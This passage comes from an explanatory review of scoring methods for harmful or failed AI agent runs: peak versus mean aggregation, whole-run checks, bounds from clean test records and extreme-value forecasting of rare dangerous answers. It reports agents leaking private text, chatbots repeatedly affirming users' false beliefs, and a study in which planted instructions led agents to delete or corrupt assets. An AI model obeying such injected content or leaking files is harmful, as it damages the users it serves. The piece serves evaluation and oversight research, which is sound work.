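The labels are the weakest part of the study. Yu and colleagues assigned them using a fixed set of rules and had no one audit them independently. The rules for leaks match exact copies of marked private text, so they could miss a paraphrased leak. The researchers also rewrote the markers in 27 of the Qwen2.5 records and did not measure the effect. These problems affect the 13.3% figure but not the proof. The labels also ignore repeated harm within a run, and the 130 harmful Qwen2.5 runs contained 169 harmful events.

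### When an average works better

Other evidence favours averages. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for runs in which an agent failed at its task without any error message. They scored each step by how far the model's internal activity was from what is usual in successful runs, then compared four ways of combining those scores. The table gives the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, for five of their 13 datasets, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

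| Task and model | Peak | Mean | Mean of top three | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Llama 8B | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.710 |
| Customer service, Llama 8B, different simulated customers | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.725 | 0.596 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen 7B | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen 32B | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.656 |
| Financial questions, Llama 8B | 0.726 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.758 |

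The peak score was best or tied for best on only three of the 13 datasets, and the mean of the top three scores was significantly better on three others. Naagarajan and Streif explain that a wrong answer in arithmetic slightly disturbs several steps, while a customer service agent that gives up usually does so in a single step.

Suppose a run has ten steps, and each step's score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If a failure adds 3 points to one step, ranking runs by their peak score places a failed run above a successful one about 92% of the time, while ranking by the mean does so about 75% of the time. If the failure instead adds 0.3 points to every step, the rate for the mean is still about 75%, but the rate for the peak drops to about 64%.

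In this study, a step's score is noisy evidence that something went wrong, and averaging cancels some of the noise. If the reviewer knows what each act did, a severity score has little noise to cancel, so this argument for the mean doesn't apply. Many of the failures in the study were also harmless, such as handing a customer over to a human too early.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with conditions such as depression or psychosis. AI judges rated each chatbot reply and, separately, each whole conversation. The mean rating of the replies closely tracked the rating of the whole conversation, with a correlation of 0.87.

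The mean suited this study partly because the harm usually built up. A chatbot might confirm a user's false belief again and again, and ratings of concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on. The study also ended each conversation after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. This left no long harmless stretch to dilute the harm, as there might be if a real user went on to discuss recipes for another hundred exchanges.

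The correlation also doesn't show that the mean is better than the peak, because the two are likely to rise together in such short conversations. And an AI judge that rates a conversation as a whole may be averaging, as the students who rated fines and scholarships seemed to do.

The mean should therefore work well when the signs of harm are spread over many acts and the records are of similar length. The peak should work better when one act decides the outcome, if the scores are accurate. In the mental-health study, two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41. When ratings are that noisy, the highest one in a long conversation would partly reflect error, because peaks tend to grow with the length of a record.

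Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that a reply can affect later ones. When they replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the next five replies were rated about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. The original reply's rating doesn't include that effect.

### Final answers that hide earlier failures

A reviewer could ignore the steps and check only the agent's final answer. Opoku and Banahene show what this leaves out. If a checker accepts some runs and rejects others, then

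$$P(\text{accepted with any failure}) = P(\text{accepted with a bad answer}) + P(\text{accepted with a good answer but an earlier failure})$$

Checking answers can only control the chance of accepting a bad answer. Suppose a checker accepts 900 of 1,000 runs. The answer is wrong in 20 of the accepted runs. In another 100, the answer looks fine, but the agent relied on the wrong document. Accepted failures make up 2% of all runs if only wrong answers are counted, but the true figure is 12%.

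Opoku and Banahene tested this on questions that an agent had to answer from a passage it retrieved, then made the right passage harder to find. They aimed to accept failures in at most 8% of all runs. A check on the final answer accepted failures in 31.7% of runs, while a score for the whole run kept the figure close to zero. Part of that improvement came from rejecting more runs, since the whole-run score rejected 69% and the final-answer check 45%. A second test is more convincing because both methods rejected about 58% to 59% of runs. In that test, the final-answer check accepted failures in 12.2% of runs and the whole-run score in 1.0%.

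Most of the tests used simulated failures. In the second test, the researchers deliberately let unsupported answers look confident, so a check on confidence was bound to perform poorly. The results show that the problem can be serious, but not how often it occurs in practice.

The whole-run score combines the risk scores of the steps using the formula for the chance of at least one grave event. This method counts a run as a failure even if the agent notices its mistake and corrects it. That is right if the agent sent a private file, since a later correction doesn't bring the file back, but it seems too strict if the agent only opened the wrong document and then found the right one.

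### Mixing the worst steps with the peak

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, argue that averages over a whole run give too little weight to the few episodes that decide whether it fails. They score each step by the strongest of four warning signs:

- The model gave low probabilities to its own words.
- The agent is repeating itself.
- A tool's result doesn't match the agent's action.
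- The user's reply doesn't match what the agent said.

They then combine the steps with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-w) \times \text{mean of the worst share of steps} + w \times \text{peak}$$

In tests with simulated customers, this measure was up to 37.1% better than existing ones at predicting which runs would fail. It used new warning signs as well as a new formula, so that figure doesn't show how much the formula contributed.

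The formula reduces the padding problem without removing it. Here are the three example sequences with a weight of 0.5 and the worst 5% of acts:

| Sequence | Score | Score after 800 harmless acts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 36.4 |

The score can't fall below half the peak, however long the padding is. But adding the same number of harmless acts to A and C reverses their ranking. C's score falls more because it depends on ten grave acts, which make up a shrinking share of the tail as the padding grows.

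Tayebati and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a low score implies a low chance of failure. Their upper bound on that chance multiplies the score by the number of steps in the tail, which turns the tail average back into a total. For the same score, the bound is therefore higher in a longer run.

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) keeps a weighted average but also reports how much the scores vary around it. A reviewer who sees a low average with a high variance knows to look for outliers. AURA averages over different kinds of risk within one action, but the same method can also be applied to the acts in a record. A and B have similar means, 1.4 and 2, but their standard deviations are 6.3 and 0. Padding lowers the standard deviation too, though more slowly than the mean. Adding 800 harmless acts lowers A's standard deviation to 2.9.

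### From toxic replies to harmful runs

Researchers were scoring language models by their worst outputs before agents were common. Gehman and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, had models continue each prompt 25 times and used an automatic service to rate the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. They reported two measures:

- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 ratings, averaged over the prompts.
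- *Toxicity probability* is the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations has a rating of 0.5 or more.

For non-toxic prompts, all five models had a toxicity probability near or above 0.5. If each continuation independently had a 2.7% chance of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be about 0.5. A user normally sees only one of these continuations, which are alternative responses to the same prompt rather than successive actions in one record. Both measures rise with the number of continuations (*Aya Model*, 2024), so results based on different numbers of continuations aren't comparable.

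The measures are still in use, but their details have changed. *Whispering Experts* (2024) replaced the rating service with a fixed classifier, because the service's owner can change the underlying model without notice. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures but describes toxicity probability as an average toxicity score, so the name may not refer to the same quantity in every paper.

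Researchers testing agents now often check whether a whole run had a harmful effect. Kuang and colleagues gave 450 tasks to three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each in three agent programs. The user's request was always harmless, but an attacker had planted instructions in something the agent would read. They counted an attack as successful only if the evidence confirmed the intended damage, which happened in 37.5% of the 4,050 runs. An AI judge also rated the harm in each run from 0 to 10.

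Scoring whole runs prevents dilution within a run, but averaging across runs reintroduces it. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 4.4% of runs overall. But one of the 45 types of attack, in which content from the network led the agent to delete or corrupt an important asset, succeeded in 17 of 30 runs. It accounted for more than a quarter of all successful attacks on the model.

The average harm rating may also hide severe cases, as Kuang and colleagues acknowledge. It was between 2 and 4 for most categories, which they take to mean that harmful behaviour generally failed or only partly succeeded. But an average of 3 could also come from a rating of 10 in 30% of the runs and 0 in the rest. A table of how many runs received each rating would show which of these happened.

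The success rates also depend on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if the attack worked in at least two of three trial runs with one model and agent program. The rates therefore measure how well the agents resist attacks already known to work, not the risk in ordinary use.

### What a clean record leaves open

An agent may complete every test without a grave act and still commit one later. Suppose it completes 300 runs with none. If the chance of a grave act in each run is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is

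$$(1-p)^{300}$$

Suppose an agent commits no grave acts in 300 independent test runs. If its true rate of grave acts were 1% per run, the chance of a record this clean would be about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. For $n$ clean runs, the limit is roughly $3/n$. An agent with a rate of 1% would still commit grave acts in about 10,000 of a million runs. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs.

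The calculation assumes that the test runs are independent, that later runs resemble them, and that the reviewers notice every grave act. If the reviewers miss half of these acts, the limit doubles to about 2%.

Automatic detectors let people check more runs, but most of their alarms are false when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector caught 63% of failures when they set it to flag 10% of successful runs. If 1% of 10,000 runs were failures, it would flag about 63 failed runs and 990 successful ones, so about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first.

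### Forecasting rare acts from near misses

A tester can learn more from a clean record by estimating how close each test came to a grave result. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to predict failures that haven't occurred yet. A language model can answer the same query in many ways, so even a query that gets a safe answer has some probability of getting a dangerous one. The researchers call this probability the query's *elicitation probability* and estimate it for every query in the test.

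The next step uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The researchers assume that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-d}$$

where $c$ and $d$ are positive constants. They fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test, then calculate $Q(n)$ for a much larger number of queries. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. The table shows an invented example in which that factor is two thirds.

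| $n$ | $-\ln Q(n)$ | $Q(n)$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

In a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each, the tester would almost certainly see no dangerous answer. But among a million queries, the most dangerous one would probably have a chance of several per cent of producing a dangerous answer each time it was asked.

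Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities that correspond to scoring rules used throughout this subject. The *worst-query risk* is the highest, or peak, elicitation probability. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one dangerous answer if each query is answered once.

The method was tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries instead of only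 the highest-risk ones. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Because the method fits only ten values, one unusual query can change the forecast a great deal, and the test may contain no example of the most dangerous kind of query. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which would not be true if attackers changed their approach after failing.

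These tests on dangerous substances concerned single replies. To forecast a leak that takes several acts, a tester would need to estimate the probability that a whole run leaks the file, perhaps by repeating each task thousands of times. The tester would also need a scorer that recognises the leak. If the scorer treats the email as an ordinary message, every estimated probability is zero, so the tester has nothing to extrapolate from.
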